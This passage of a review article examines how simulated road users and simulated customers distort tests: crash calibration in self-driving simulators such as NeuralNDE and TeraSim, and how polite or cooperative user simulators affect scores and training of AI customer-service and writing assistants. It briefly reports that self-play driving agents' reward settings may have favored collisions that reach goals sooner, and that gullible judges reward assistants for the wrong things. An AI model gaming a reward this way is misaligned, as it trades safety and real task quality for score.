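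Those figures make the agents look somewhat better than they are, because many vehicles started beside their destinations and only had to stay put. Excluding those vehicles, the collision rate was 1.8 percent and the off-road rate 0.6 percent. In 896 of the 10,000 test scenes, something went wrong for at least one vehicle, which is still close to the one scene in ten that counts as a nuisance in the argument for reliability.

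This approach holds up fairly well against the warning by Montali and colleagues when it is used to simulate ordinary traffic. An engineer who wants to know whether a car can merge smoothly in light rain doesn't need a random pileup behind it. The approach is riskier for counting crashes. The agents lose points for any contact, whoever causes it, so they have an incentive to get out of the way of a car that is driving badly. They also learned in traffic where every other vehicle had the same incentive. A tested car that forces its way into gaps might therefore have far fewer accidents among these agents than among real people, some of whom aren't paying attention. Cornelisse and colleagues didn't test this, but one could do so by putting a deliberately bad planner among the agents and checking whether it crashes as often as it would among real drivers.

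The agents aren't careful by human standards, either. Cornelisse and colleagues estimate that they crash about once every 30 minutes. At 30 miles per hour, that is once every 15 miles, compared with roughly once every 330,000 miles for drivers in Michigan. Many of the failures occurred at roundabouts, in tight corners and in crowded scenes. The reward settings may even have encouraged a few, since a collision brought a net gain in reward if it got the vehicle to its destination more than seven seconds sooner. So even without human error, the agents still make many errors of their own. The paper suggests that designers could tune the agents to a chosen collision rate, but a rate alone doesn't specify who hits whom, or how.

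A rule against collisions doesn't prevent other kinds of bad driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that agents trained purely by self-play drove fast, cut in and squeezed through narrow gaps. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from a small sample of recorded human driving, the agents kept larger distances and yielded at junctions, and their average time to finish rose from 38 time steps to 64.

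The comparison also separates realism from safety. In these tests, a single agent drove among vehicles that replayed their recorded paths, and the researchers counted the collisions that were the agent's fault:

| Training | Waymo realism score | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 0.680 | 2.1% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of recorded driving | 0.725 | 0.7% |
| Imitation of 52 days of recorded driving | 0.755 | 1.6% |

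The least realistic model by Waymo's metric was the most dangerous, but the most realistic wasn't the safest. Adding 30 minutes of human data made the self-play agents better behaved, but all of it came from the car that made the recordings, because that car's trajectories are usually of the highest quality. Using only that car avoids many tracking errors but leaves out the ordinary drivers around it, including any who were driving badly.

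### NeuralNDE: choosing which crashes to allow

*Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism*, a 2023 paper by Yan and colleagues, presents NeuralNDE, a simulator that takes its crash frequencies from outside the driving data. It simulates a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor that had the fourth-highest crash rate of any roundabout in Michigan.

The *behavior network* imitates traffic that roadside sensors recorded. From the last two seconds of every vehicle's movement, it predicts a range of possible next positions and picks one at random. Yan and colleagues also trained a second network to distinguish simulated trajectories from real ones, and used it to train the behavior network to produce more realistic movements. The behavior network reproduces ordinary speeds, distances and yielding well, but its simulated cars crash far too often. Two cars in a roundabout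 may pass within a meter of each other, so a small random error in position can make them collide.

The *conflict critic* checks the predicted positions every 0.4 seconds. If two vehicles are about to overlap, it classifies the crash, for example as a rear-end collision or a sideswipe. It then lets the crash happen with a probability that depends on the type.

If the critic rejects the crash, the *safety mapping network* changes the vehicles' movements just enough to avoid it. This network learned from a physical rule in which vehicles on a collision course repel each other. The simulated drivers brake or speed up at the last moment, as if they had just noticed the danger.

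The acceptance probabilities come from a calibration in two steps, which Yan and colleagues describe in detail. First they use the same probability for all crash types and look for the value that gives the right total. They start with a guess $p_1$, run the simulation, and measure its crash rate $c_1$. If $c$ is the real crash rate, the next guess is

$$p_2=p_1\,\frac{c}{c_1}$$

They repeat this until the simulated rate is close enough to the real one. Call the final value $p_u$. In the second step, they give each crash type $j$ its own probability,

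$$p_a(j)=p_u\,\frac{r(j)}{s(j)}$$

where $r(j)$ is the type's share of real crashes and $s(j)$ is its share of simulated crashes when every type has the same probability. Types that the simulation produces too often become less likely to get through, and types that it produces too rarely become more likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the behavior network sends cars into each other 500 times per 10,000 kilometers, and that the real rate is 1.25 crashes. With a first guess of 0.01, the critic accepts 5 crashes, four times too many. The next guess is 0.01 × 1.25/5 = 0.0025, which gives 1.25 crashes, as it should. But half of the simulated crashes are rear-end collisions, and in reality only a fifth are. The second step corrects the mix:

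| Crash type | Predicted per 10,000 km | Simulated share | Real share | Acceptance probability | Accepted per 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 250 | 50% | 20% | 0.0010 | 0.25 |
| Angle | 150 | 30% | 60% | 0.0050 | 0.75 |
| Sideswipe | 100 | 20% | 20% | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Total | 500 | 100% | 100% | | 1.25 |

For angle crashes, in which one car typically drives into the side of another, the probability is 0.0025 × 60/30 = 0.005. The total stays at 1.25, and the three types now occur in the right proportions. A real simulation won't match the formula exactly. For example, two cars that have just avoided a crash may be on a collision course again 0.4 seconds later and have another chance to crash. That is presumably one reason the first step needs repeating.

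### How good is the match?

In about 15,000 hours of simulated traffic, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometers, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout. The mix of crash types was also close to the real one. These results show that the calibration works, but they aren't independent evidence of realism, because Yan and colleagues adjusted the simulator until those two statistics matched. Crash severity and the distances and time gaps between vehicles in near-misses are stronger evidence, because they resembled the real data without being calibrated.

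The comparison covers a single roundabout. Yan and colleagues simulated a second one in Germany, but checked only its ordinary traffic. They also simulated a small network joining an intersection and a roundabout, but used traffic from another simulator in place of real traffic. The Ann Arbor roundabout's crash rate is about 65 times the rate that Liu and colleagues use for Michigan as a whole, so acceptance probabilities that suit it would be wrong almost anywhere else. A builder would have to repeat the calibration for each new place, and most places don't have sensors recording every car.

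What counts as a crash also differs between the real data and the simulation. The real figures are based on police reports from 2016 to 2020, and drivers often don't report a scraped bumper. In the simulation, any overlap between two vehicles, however slight, counts as a crash. If the simulated total matches the number of reported crashes, the simulation probably has too few minor ones.

The safety mapping network could hide failures in a self-driving car under test. Yan and colleagues calibrated the critic on traffic in which simulated humans drove every vehicle. Suppose a developer adds a self-driving car that often pulls out too late. It will cause many more predicted crashes, but with probabilities like those in the table, the critic will still reject more than 99 percent of them, so the simulated drivers will save the car from nearly all its mistakes. Real drivers would also save it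 from many of them, but calibration on human traffic can't establish how many. The developer would need to check the acceptance probabilities against accidents between human drivers and automated cars.

### Giving drivers a reason to crash

NeuralNDE controls how often drivers crash but doesn't represent why. Its crashes are random errors that the critic accepted, and they don't result from drivers being tired or looking at a phone. The same research group has since simulated lapses of attention that can lead to crashes. In the simulator that Liu and colleagues describe in Part I of their 2026 study, each driver has some probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. Most of these lapses are harmless, but sometimes a driver fails to see a car in the next lane and cuts in on it, or turns left across someone's path.

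Liu and colleagues base their calibration on studies of why people crash. In the taxonomy they follow, about 41 percent of crashes come from failures of recognition, such as not seeing another car, 33 percent from bad decisions, 11 percent from poor control of the vehicle and 7 percent from sleep. They estimate how much each kind of error contributes to each type of crash, then raise or lower the errors' probabilities until the simulated crash types match the real ones. They change each probability by at most a factor of two per round, because the relation between errors and crashes is only roughly proportional, then rerun the simulation and recalculate.

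*TeraSim* (2025) presents the simulation platform behind this work. In the 2025 version of the study, Liu and colleagues report 2.93 simulated crashes per million miles against a real figure of 3.00. As with NeuralNDE, the calibration is meant to produce this kind of agreement, so a large gap would be surprising. The figures also come from different places, since the simulated roads are those of Mcity, a closed test track at the University of Michigan, and the real rate is for the state. Liu and colleagues had no real data to compare with the simulated ordinary traffic on the track.

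Simulating an inattentive driver is still better than simulating a random collision. Simulated drivers may ignore the tested car as well as one another, so they won't always save it from a crash. But the method covers fewer kinds of misbehavior than the statistics it is based on. Bad decisions cause a third of crashes, whereas these simulated drivers err by failing to notice something. In Reason and colleagues' terms for real drivers, the model simulates errors but hardly any violations. A driver who runs a red light without seeing it and one who speeds up to beat it may cause the same type of crash, but they approach the junction differently, and a self-driving car might spot only one of them in time.

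Bad drivers in this simulator revealed two faults in Autoware.Universe, the open-source software whose crash rate was about a thousand times the human one. A simulation in which everyone yielded correctly would have missed both. In one roundabout, Autoware had priority over cars waiting to enter. When an aggressive driver entered anyway, the software reacted only once the other car was in its path, and several crashes followed. Liu and colleagues find it understandable that the software kept to its right of way, but say it should be more careful with drivers who show no intention of stopping. In another roundabout, a simulated car edged slightly into Autoware's path as it entered. Autoware planned a way around the car, hit an unknown error and got stuck. Its developers fixed that problem after the researchers reported it.

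Other recent simulators control the misbehavior more directly. Peng and colleagues used real statistics on crash types to guide how they turned ordinary recorded scenes into crashes. The generated crashes had a similar mix of types, partly because those statistics guided the process. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tests self-driving planners among agents that a researcher can make cautious or aggressive. The aggressive agents tended to drive faster and overtake more, though in some scenes they didn't behave as intended. Labeling agents this way helps researchers find which kinds of drivers cause problems for a planner, but it doesn't show how common those drivers are on real roads.

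### What self-driving companies do

Outsiders cannot easily check how companies simulate reckless or drunk drivers. Liu and colleagues reviewed what Waymo, Cruise and Aurora had published about their safety testing and found the details of the test protocols largely inaccessible. Waabi, a self-driving company, has criticized the industry for largely neglecting to measure how realistic its simulations are. It wants to judge a simulator by whether the self-driving vehicle behaves the same way in simulation as it does in the same situation on a real road. This is a sensible check on the whole system, but it covers reckless drivers only if the vehicle has encountered them on the road.

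One way to avoid inventing bad drivers is to reconstruct real crashes. Yan and colleagues cite 2021 work by Scanlon, Kusano and others, who reconstructed fatal crashes from police reports and other records and simulated how Waymo's car would have driven in them. The people in these reconstructions misbehave as the real ones did, as far as the records show. Near-misses are hard to reconstruct this way because they seldom leave enough information. Fatal crashes are also an unusual sample of bad driving, so they are better suited to stress tests than to estimating crash rates.

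Companies need to simulate ordinary drivers well, not only reckless ones. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90 percent of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand. If that is right, a simulator that modeled every drunk driver accurately but made ordinary drivers too predictable would still miss most of these crashes. Dangerous behavior may still be important to simulate, since the remaining crashes may be the worst ones.

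Outside testers can also study how a company's car responds to bad behavior without the company's help. At Mcity, Liu and colleagues mounted a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that were safe to drive over. They sent the dummy car across the path of a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software, and the dummy child across the street away from a crosswalk. The Tesla avoided a collision in all ten trials, five of each kind. Ten trials are far too few to estimate a crash rate, but the researchers could control exactly how badly the other road user behaved, and they needed no access to Tesla's software.

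## Do polite simulated users make AI agents look better than they are?

Simulated drivers mostly crash too often, but simulated customers have a reputation for behaving too well. Researchers who compare them with real people tend to find them wordy, courteous and patient, and many conclude that AI agents tested on them score too high. There is good evidence that simulated customers are too courteous, at least for models from 2024 and 2025, but it is much less clear that their courtesy is what raises the scores.

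Most of the evidence comes from the customer service test τ-bench, which has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky keyboard that is full-size and backlit, he wants to exchange only the thermostat. Only the simulated customer sees these instructions, so the agent has to find out what he wants while following the shop's policies. To pass, the agent must leave the database in the one correct state and tell the customer everything the task requires.

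### Replacing the simulator with people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of customer, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The people worked in three separate groups that each covered all 165 tasks, and the agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of the resulting 495 conversations. It did better with most of the general-purpose models among the simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with the most favorable one. That 14-point gap is the largest for any simulator, so it overstates the typical gap. But chance is an unlikely explanation, because the human figure has a standard error of only about 2 points.

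The simulated customers also wrote differently. The contrast with GPT-4o was especially strong:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| contain "please", "thanks", "sorry" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| are one or two words long | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong reservation. The human customer answered "No" and then typed "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologized and asked the agent to help find the right one. In a retail task, a person who was asked for a name and ZIP code typed only those and needed eight turns to return an air purifier, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and needed three.

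The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers interpret it as showing that simulators quietly change course after the agent makes a mistake, whereas a person would complain. But the measure counts phrases such as "instead" and "on second thought" in any message, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

The researchers combined their comparisons into the *User-Sim Index*, which runs from 0 to 100:

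$$\mathrm{USI}=\frac{D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\mathrm{ECE})+100(1-\mathrm{MAE})}{6}$$

The four $D$ terms are the study's measures of style, information, clarification and reactions to errors. Each is an average over several behaviors. If a behavior has the value $M$ for the model and $H$ for people, its score is $100\times 2\min(M,H)/(M+H)$. GPT-4o's politeness scores 100 × 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, and its rate of very short messages scores about 7.

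ECE, the expected calibration error, is the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, averaged over five levels of task difficulty. MAE, the mean absolute error, compares the ratings that simulated and real customers gave the agent in a survey afterward.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the three groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The difference is large, but only one of the score's six components measures whether the agent succeeds as often with simulated users as it does with people.

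### A smaller gap in a second experiment

Seshadri and colleagues used 18 of the retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent, and recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time with Americans and exactly 50 percent with simulated customers, so on average the simulator overstated the agent's success with Americans by about 5 points. The simulated figure is exactly 50 percent because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They had run each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer, and they picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five.

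Even that average combines different results for two groups of Americans. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English, so the simulator was about right overall for them, but only 39.4 percent of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The calibration error, which here averages the gaps over six levels of difficulty, was 11.7 points for the white speakers and 20.3 for the Black speakers. Among 18-to-34-year-olds, it was 18.9 points for both AAVE speakers and Indian participants. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

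Changing the simulator can affect an agent's score as much as replacing the simulator with a person. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. With a newer agent, GPT-5.5, *UserProxyBench* found average scores between 64.4 and 79.6 percent, depending on who played the customer.

Other benchmarks are less sensitive to the choice of simulator. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, the standard deviation across simulators was 2.2 points on the main measure. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), which covers long business tasks, success ranged from 30.7 to 36.0 percent. These small spreads don't show that the simulators behave like people, because simulators that share the same unrealistic habits could also produce similar results.

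### How much is regression to the mean?

Seshadri and colleagues report that tests with simulated customers underestimate the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderate ones. On the three tasks the agent failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with real American users. On the three tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 percent, it succeeded 39.0 percent of the time with these users.

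Some of this would have happened even with a perfect simulator, because five runs give only a rough measure of a task's success rate. A task that really succeeds 20 percent of the time with simulated customers has a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five runs and landing in the 0 percent group. If it were run again with the same simulator, it would probably do better than 0. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of things picked for an extreme result to be less extreme the next time.

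We can estimate the size of the effect by assuming that the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. A task with $k$ successes in five runs would then have an expected true rate of $(k+1)/7$.

| Simulated successes | Observed rate | Expected if rerun with the same simulator | With Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 14% | 30.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 57% | 39.0% |

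Regression to the mean explains nearly half of the gap on the hardest tasks. It may explain more, because retail tasks are easier than an even spread of difficulty would imply. Their success rate in the same setup was 67.8 percent, which suggests that many tasks with five failures had failed by chance.

Regression to the mean doesn't explain the gap on moderate tasks. It should barely move that group, and if anything should move it up toward the average of 67.8 percent. But the result depends on three tasks and 15 simulated runs. Under the even-spread assumption, the group's true simulated rate is 57 percent with a standard deviation of about 10 points, so 39 percent is a little less than two standard deviations away. This was also one of the two largest gaps among six groups, so it could be partly luck.

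A cleaner experiment would sort the tasks using one batch of simulated runs and compare people with a second batch. The study with 451 people mostly avoids the problem by sorting tasks according to their average success across all its simulators.

### Is politeness the cause?

To test politeness directly, Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to use words such as "please" and "sorry" at most once or twice per conversation. The agent's success rate fell from 50.0 to 46.7 percent. On 18 tasks with five runs each, that is three fewer successes out of 90, which could easily be chance.

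They also found that 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty group, which they took as a sign that the simulator is sensitive to its instructions. But by the same even-spread calculation, repeating the five runs with the original instructions would also have moved about 11 tasks. The experiment is too small to rule out a modest effect of politeness, but it provides little evidence for one.

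Two other comparisons count against politeness as the main cause. American speakers of Standard American English and AAVE used polite words almost equally often, in 19.1 and 19.7 percent of messages respectively, but the agent did 11 points worse with the AAVE speakers. In the study with 451 people, GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for human-like communication style, yet it had the lowest calibration error in the main results, at 0.096, compared with a difference of 0.081 between groups of people. Across the 12 general-purpose models in those results, the correlation between human-like style and calibration error is only about −0.14.

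Simulated customers could make the agent's task easier by volunteering details such as their name, order number and preferred refund too early, but this doesn't seem to have produced a large boost in success. *UserProxyBench* found that giving information too early was the most common fault among simulated users, and that the agent's success was 4 points lower when it occurred than when it didn't. When the simulated user strayed from the assigned goal, success was 52 points lower. These are comparisons between conversations, not experiments, and simulated users may volunteer information more often in harder tasks.

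Benchmark designers check their simulators mainly for errors that could make the agent fail. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), annotators found that the simulated user made an error that could make even a correct agent fail in 4 of 194 conversations. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, similarly separates critical errors from benign ones. By this standard, a simulated user that made the task too easy would count as harmless, or annotators might not mark an error at all.

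### Low scores can come from bad acting

An agent may score lower with simulated users trained to seem human for reasons other than their realism. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* included four models that their developers had fine-tuned to imitate users or to sound more human, and the agent scored below the human baseline with all four. The researchers attributed this to the models' poor ability to follow complicated instructions. One of the models, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. The four scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, below most of the ordinary chat models.

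This complicates a finding that the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) attributes to Naous and colleagues, the developers of UserLM. They found that assistants do substantially worse with simulators trained on real users' messages, and the survey takes this to mean that cooperative simulators had been hiding the assistants' weaknesses. That may be right for the conversations they studied. But an assistant can also score lower because the simulated customer has forgotten what to ask for, so a lower score alone doesn't show that the simulator is realistic.

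People forget too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and judged who was responsible:

| Who caused the failure | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| The customer | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Both, or something else | 13.3% | 11.1% |

Combined with the overall failure rates, this means the agent alone was at fault in about 13 percent of conversations with people and 24 percent of those with simulated customers. By that measure, the simulator made the agent look worse. The comparison is rough, partly because a customer who derails a conversation early gives the agent less opportunity to make its own mistakes.

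Paid participants are an imperfect stand-in for real customers. A participant may overlook half a sentence in the instructions and never mention the thermostat, while a real customer who wants a new thermostat is less likely to forget it. Still, real customers do mix up order numbers and change their minds, and a good agent should be able to cope with that.

Other features of the role-play have the opposite effect. The study with 451 people kept only conversations that a GPT-5 judge rated as well acted, which probably removed some of the most careless participants. Nobody in either experiment had lost money or had anything to gain from a false refund claim. The 63.6 percent success rate therefore applies to reasonably diligent volunteers, and the rate with an airline's actual customers could be higher or lower.

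The success measure is also questionable. In 70.6 percent of the conversations that the program marked as failures, the human participant thought the agent had succeeded. In 33 percent of those it marked as successes, the participant reported failure or only partial success. Customers can't see the database, so they may miss a wrong entry. But the program also rejects solutions that differ from the expected one, even if the customer would be happy with them. So an agent may look better than it is by the program's measure but not by its customers' judgment.

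### Do simulated users notice a bad agent?

If a simulated user is equally patient with good and bad agents, we can't use the test to tell the agents apart. This is a greater danger than constant politeness, which would do little harm if it raised every agent's score equally.

Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, collected conversations that can be used to check for this. They paid 897 people to have a total of 4,146 conversations with an AI assistant while shopping for clothes. About one conversation in five went to a deliberately bad assistant that misread keywords, focused on trivial details and had a weakened search engine. Participants reported frustration more often with the bad assistant (0.16 against 0.06) and satisfaction less often (0.23 against 0.38).

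A simulator given only written instructions mostly failed to react to the bad assistant. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a summary also called *ConvApparel*, describe it as "unnaturally polite and patient." Two other simulators learned from the human conversations, one by fine-tuning and the other by reading similar examples before each reply. With the bad assistant, they showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, even though they had learned only from people's conversations with the good assistant.

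None of the three could pass for human. A detector trained on both kinds of conversation was 99 percent accurate, and it gave the simulated ones an average human-likeness score of 0.004 out of 1. A simple program that looked only at words and pairs of words was 92 percent accurate, so simulators are recognizable largely by their vocabulary. Human judges can be far easier to fool. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared pairs of coding sessions and picked the simulated user as the real one 46 percent of the time, close to chance. Neither result shows whether an agent's score would be wrong, which Meshi and colleagues didn't measure. They also leave open how realistic a simulator must be to train a good assistant, a question that *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) has begun to study.

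Some newer models push back more than real users do when they simulate them. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real chats in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and had models write the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5 percent of the time after a challenge and 8.2 percent after an endorsement. GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1 percent of the time in both cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back 43.4 percent of the time after a challenge and 23.6 percent after an endorsement. Of the five simulators, only the small Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back less than people.

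As a simulated user, GPT-6 Luna seemed to react more than real users did to whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it objected 21 percent of the time when the assistant's position was correct and 49 percent when it was wrong, compared with 19 and 24 percent for real users. In one chat, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, while the simulated user explained why the claim it was supposed to be making was mistaken.

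These judgments came from other language models, and the chats were not customer service tasks. But they suggest another way a simulator could make an agent look better than it is. A simulated customer who spots errors that a real one would miss gives the agent a chance to correct them, which could raise the agent's score even if the customer is quite rude. Huang didn't measure agents' scores, so the size of this effect is still unknown.

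### Can simulated users pick the better assistant?

A developer choosing between two assistants mainly needs to know which is better. The two experiments that replaced τ-bench's simulator with people each tested only one agent that way, so they can't show whether testing with simulated customers would lead a developer to choose the worse assistant.

The best evidence that simulated and human evaluations can agree comes from Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine assistants for help with math problems or writing, then rated them. GPT-4o played the same users with the same assistants, and GPT-4o also rated the resulting conversations. To compare the two sets of ratings, Dou and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated:

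| | Math tutoring | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user with basic instructions | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simulated user with a detailed profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o rating the real conversations | 0.83 | 0.89 |

The last row is a rough upper limit. Even when GPT-4o read what real users had written, its ratings didn't match theirs perfectly. In tutoring, replacing the real user with a well-described simulated one reduced accuracy only slightly further.

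This is close to a best case, because Dou and colleagues drew each profile from the real conversation the simulator would reenact. For tutoring, the most useful details were how the user interacted, such as the length of her messages and whether she asked for clarification. Describing only her writing style helped little, which is another hint that surface manners aren't the main problem. On the writing tasks, people rated most of the assistants similarly and marked down the two small Phi-3 models, so part of that agreement may just reflect the simulator's ability to spot a weak assistant. Rank correlation also can't detect a simulator that overrates every assistant by the same amount.

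*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 human conversations from the study with 451 people and compared several ways of making simulators. The simulators that looked most human often weren't the ones that best reproduced the agent's successes and failures. Bernard and Balog had earlier reached a similar conclusion, that sounding human and giving the right result are separate achievements.

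Measures of realism can also miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, spoiled simulated users in ten ways to check whether existing measures would give them lower scores. Some of the spoiled users approved broken work, and others were lenient toward one agent. The behavioral part of the User-Sim Index scored a group of normal simulated users above a group that approved broken work only 55 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. For users who favored one agent, the figure was 58 percent, although this favoritism changed the agents' ranking. Three other sets of measures, including SimulatorArena's, gave higher combined scores to the users who approved broken work than to the normal ones.

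Zhou and colleagues' measures detected all ten faults, which is less impressive because they also designed the faults. They compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents to build things such as web apps and games. Their own simulator behaved most like the real users, but SimulatorArena's came closest to the real users' ranking of the agents.

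## Does training against overly cooperative simulated people produce worse assistants?

An overly cooperative simulated customer can make an assistant's test score inaccurate without changing the assistant. During training, however, the assistant adapts to the simulated customer, so unrealistic behavior can affect how it later treats real people.

In training, simulated people can write the messages that the assistant has to answer, and they can judge how well it did. One model can do both, but many developers use separate ones. Simulated users who are impatient or vague give the assistant practice with difficult people, while a careless or gullible judge rewards it for the wrong things.

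Let $\pi$ stand for the assistant, $u$ for the simulated person who talks, and $R(\tau)$ for the judge's score of a conversation $\tau$. Reinforcement learning adjusts $\pi$ to raise the average score:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid\pi,u)\,R(\tau)$$

If simulated customers never give a wrong order number, conversations with that mistake contribute nothing to the assistant's expected reward, so this training doesn't reward it for checking order numbers. The assistant may still check them because of earlier training or because it learned something similar elsewhere.

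### One assistant, several training partners

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, by Suh, Raj and colleagues, measures how much the choice of simulated user affects the assistant trained with it. The researchers trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and changed only the simulated user. Each user had a goal that the assistant couldn't see, such as making a text more concise. After at most five exchanges, the same two language models, which knew the goal, scored each conversation from 0 to 10. Each training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations.

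The main comparison was between a role-play simulator and a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages to ChatGPT. The role-play simulator had instructions to make vague requests, misspell words and sometimes give wrong information.

Then 283 people used the assistants to write blog posts, creative pieces and personal statements. At each turn, a participant saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and chose one. "Original" is the assistant before this training, and ties count as half a win:

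| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play simulator vs. original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs. original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned vs. role-play simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-play simulator didn't make the assistant worse, but people didn't find it better either. Training with the fine-tuned simulator improved the assistant moderately, though people still preferred the other assistant about four times in ten.

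The study may have understated that improvement, because every conversation continued from the reply the participant had chosen, so an assistant rarely had to recover from its own rejected replies. But all the tasks were writing tasks. In a separate test, Suh and colleagues found the largest advantages for the fine-tuned simulator in creative writing, role playing and editing, and no significant advantage in math or coding. People who mainly want help with code might therefore notice less improvement.

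### Do impatient personas help?

Suh and colleagues also tried to make the role-play simulator more realistic. One version began each conversation with a real user's opening message, as the fine-tuned simulator did. Another added personas. Some simulated users were in a hurry and told the assistant to stop explaining, some asked for things it couldn't do, and some typed carelessly. The personas follow *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), which found that leading agents did much worse with such users, even though the users still supplied all the information the task required.

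These assistants took only automatic tests. One was WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the next reply and other language models compare it with a checklist. In the other tests, the assistants talked with various simulators, and the judges' scores are on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is for a second fine-tuned simulator, which had learned from later conversations and took no part in the training:

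| Simulator used in training | WildBench items satisfied | Score with basic role-play | Score with fine-tuned simulator | Score with second fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-play | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-play with real opening | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| The same, with personas | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
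| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

Most of the improvement over basic role-play on WildBench came from the real opening messages, not from the personas. The assistant trained with personas beat the one trained without them only 51.0 percent of the time, which could easily be chance. In longer conversations with the fine-tuned simulators, the personas added about 2 points. That is more than sampling error in the test conversations would explain, but this assistant was trained only once per simulator, and another run might give a somewhat different result.

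A larger simulator produced a better assistant when the simulator was fine-tuned, but role-play models showed no significant gain from size. With personas, the original 14-billion-parameter role-play model produced an assistant that satisfied 57.7 percent of the checklist items, compared with 57.5 percent for a newer model of the same size and 59.2 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model. Increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the figure from 61.5 to 64.8 percent, and the assistant trained with the larger simulator won 56.8 percent of comparisons with the one trained with the smaller. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-play model writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model imitates real users more closely.

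The table also shows how a developer could overestimate an assistant's improvement. The assistant trained by basic role-play improved from 68.5 to 88.5 when tested with its own training partner, but the 283 people didn't notice the gain. Testing it with the fine-tuned simulator reduced the gain to 12 points. Part of that may reflect the judges' preferences, since this test used the same judges as training, and a realistic simulator can't correct for judges whose preferences differ from people's.

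### Was it the misbehavior?

The experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from misbehavior. The fine-tuned simulator withholds information and phrases requests ambiguously, but it probably also differs from the role-play simulator in vocabulary, message length, follow-up questions and when it ends a conversation. Any of these differences could have helped. The worst behavior was largely missing from the fine-tuned simulator's training data, because the dataset's creators had removed conversations that automatic filters flagged as toxic. Its success is therefore not evidence that abusive simulated users are useful for training.

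To isolate the effect of misbehavior, a researcher could take one fine-tuned simulator, make a second version that never withholds information or loses patience, and train an assistant with each. People would then have to try both assistants, ideally on tasks where real users often withhold information or lose patience.

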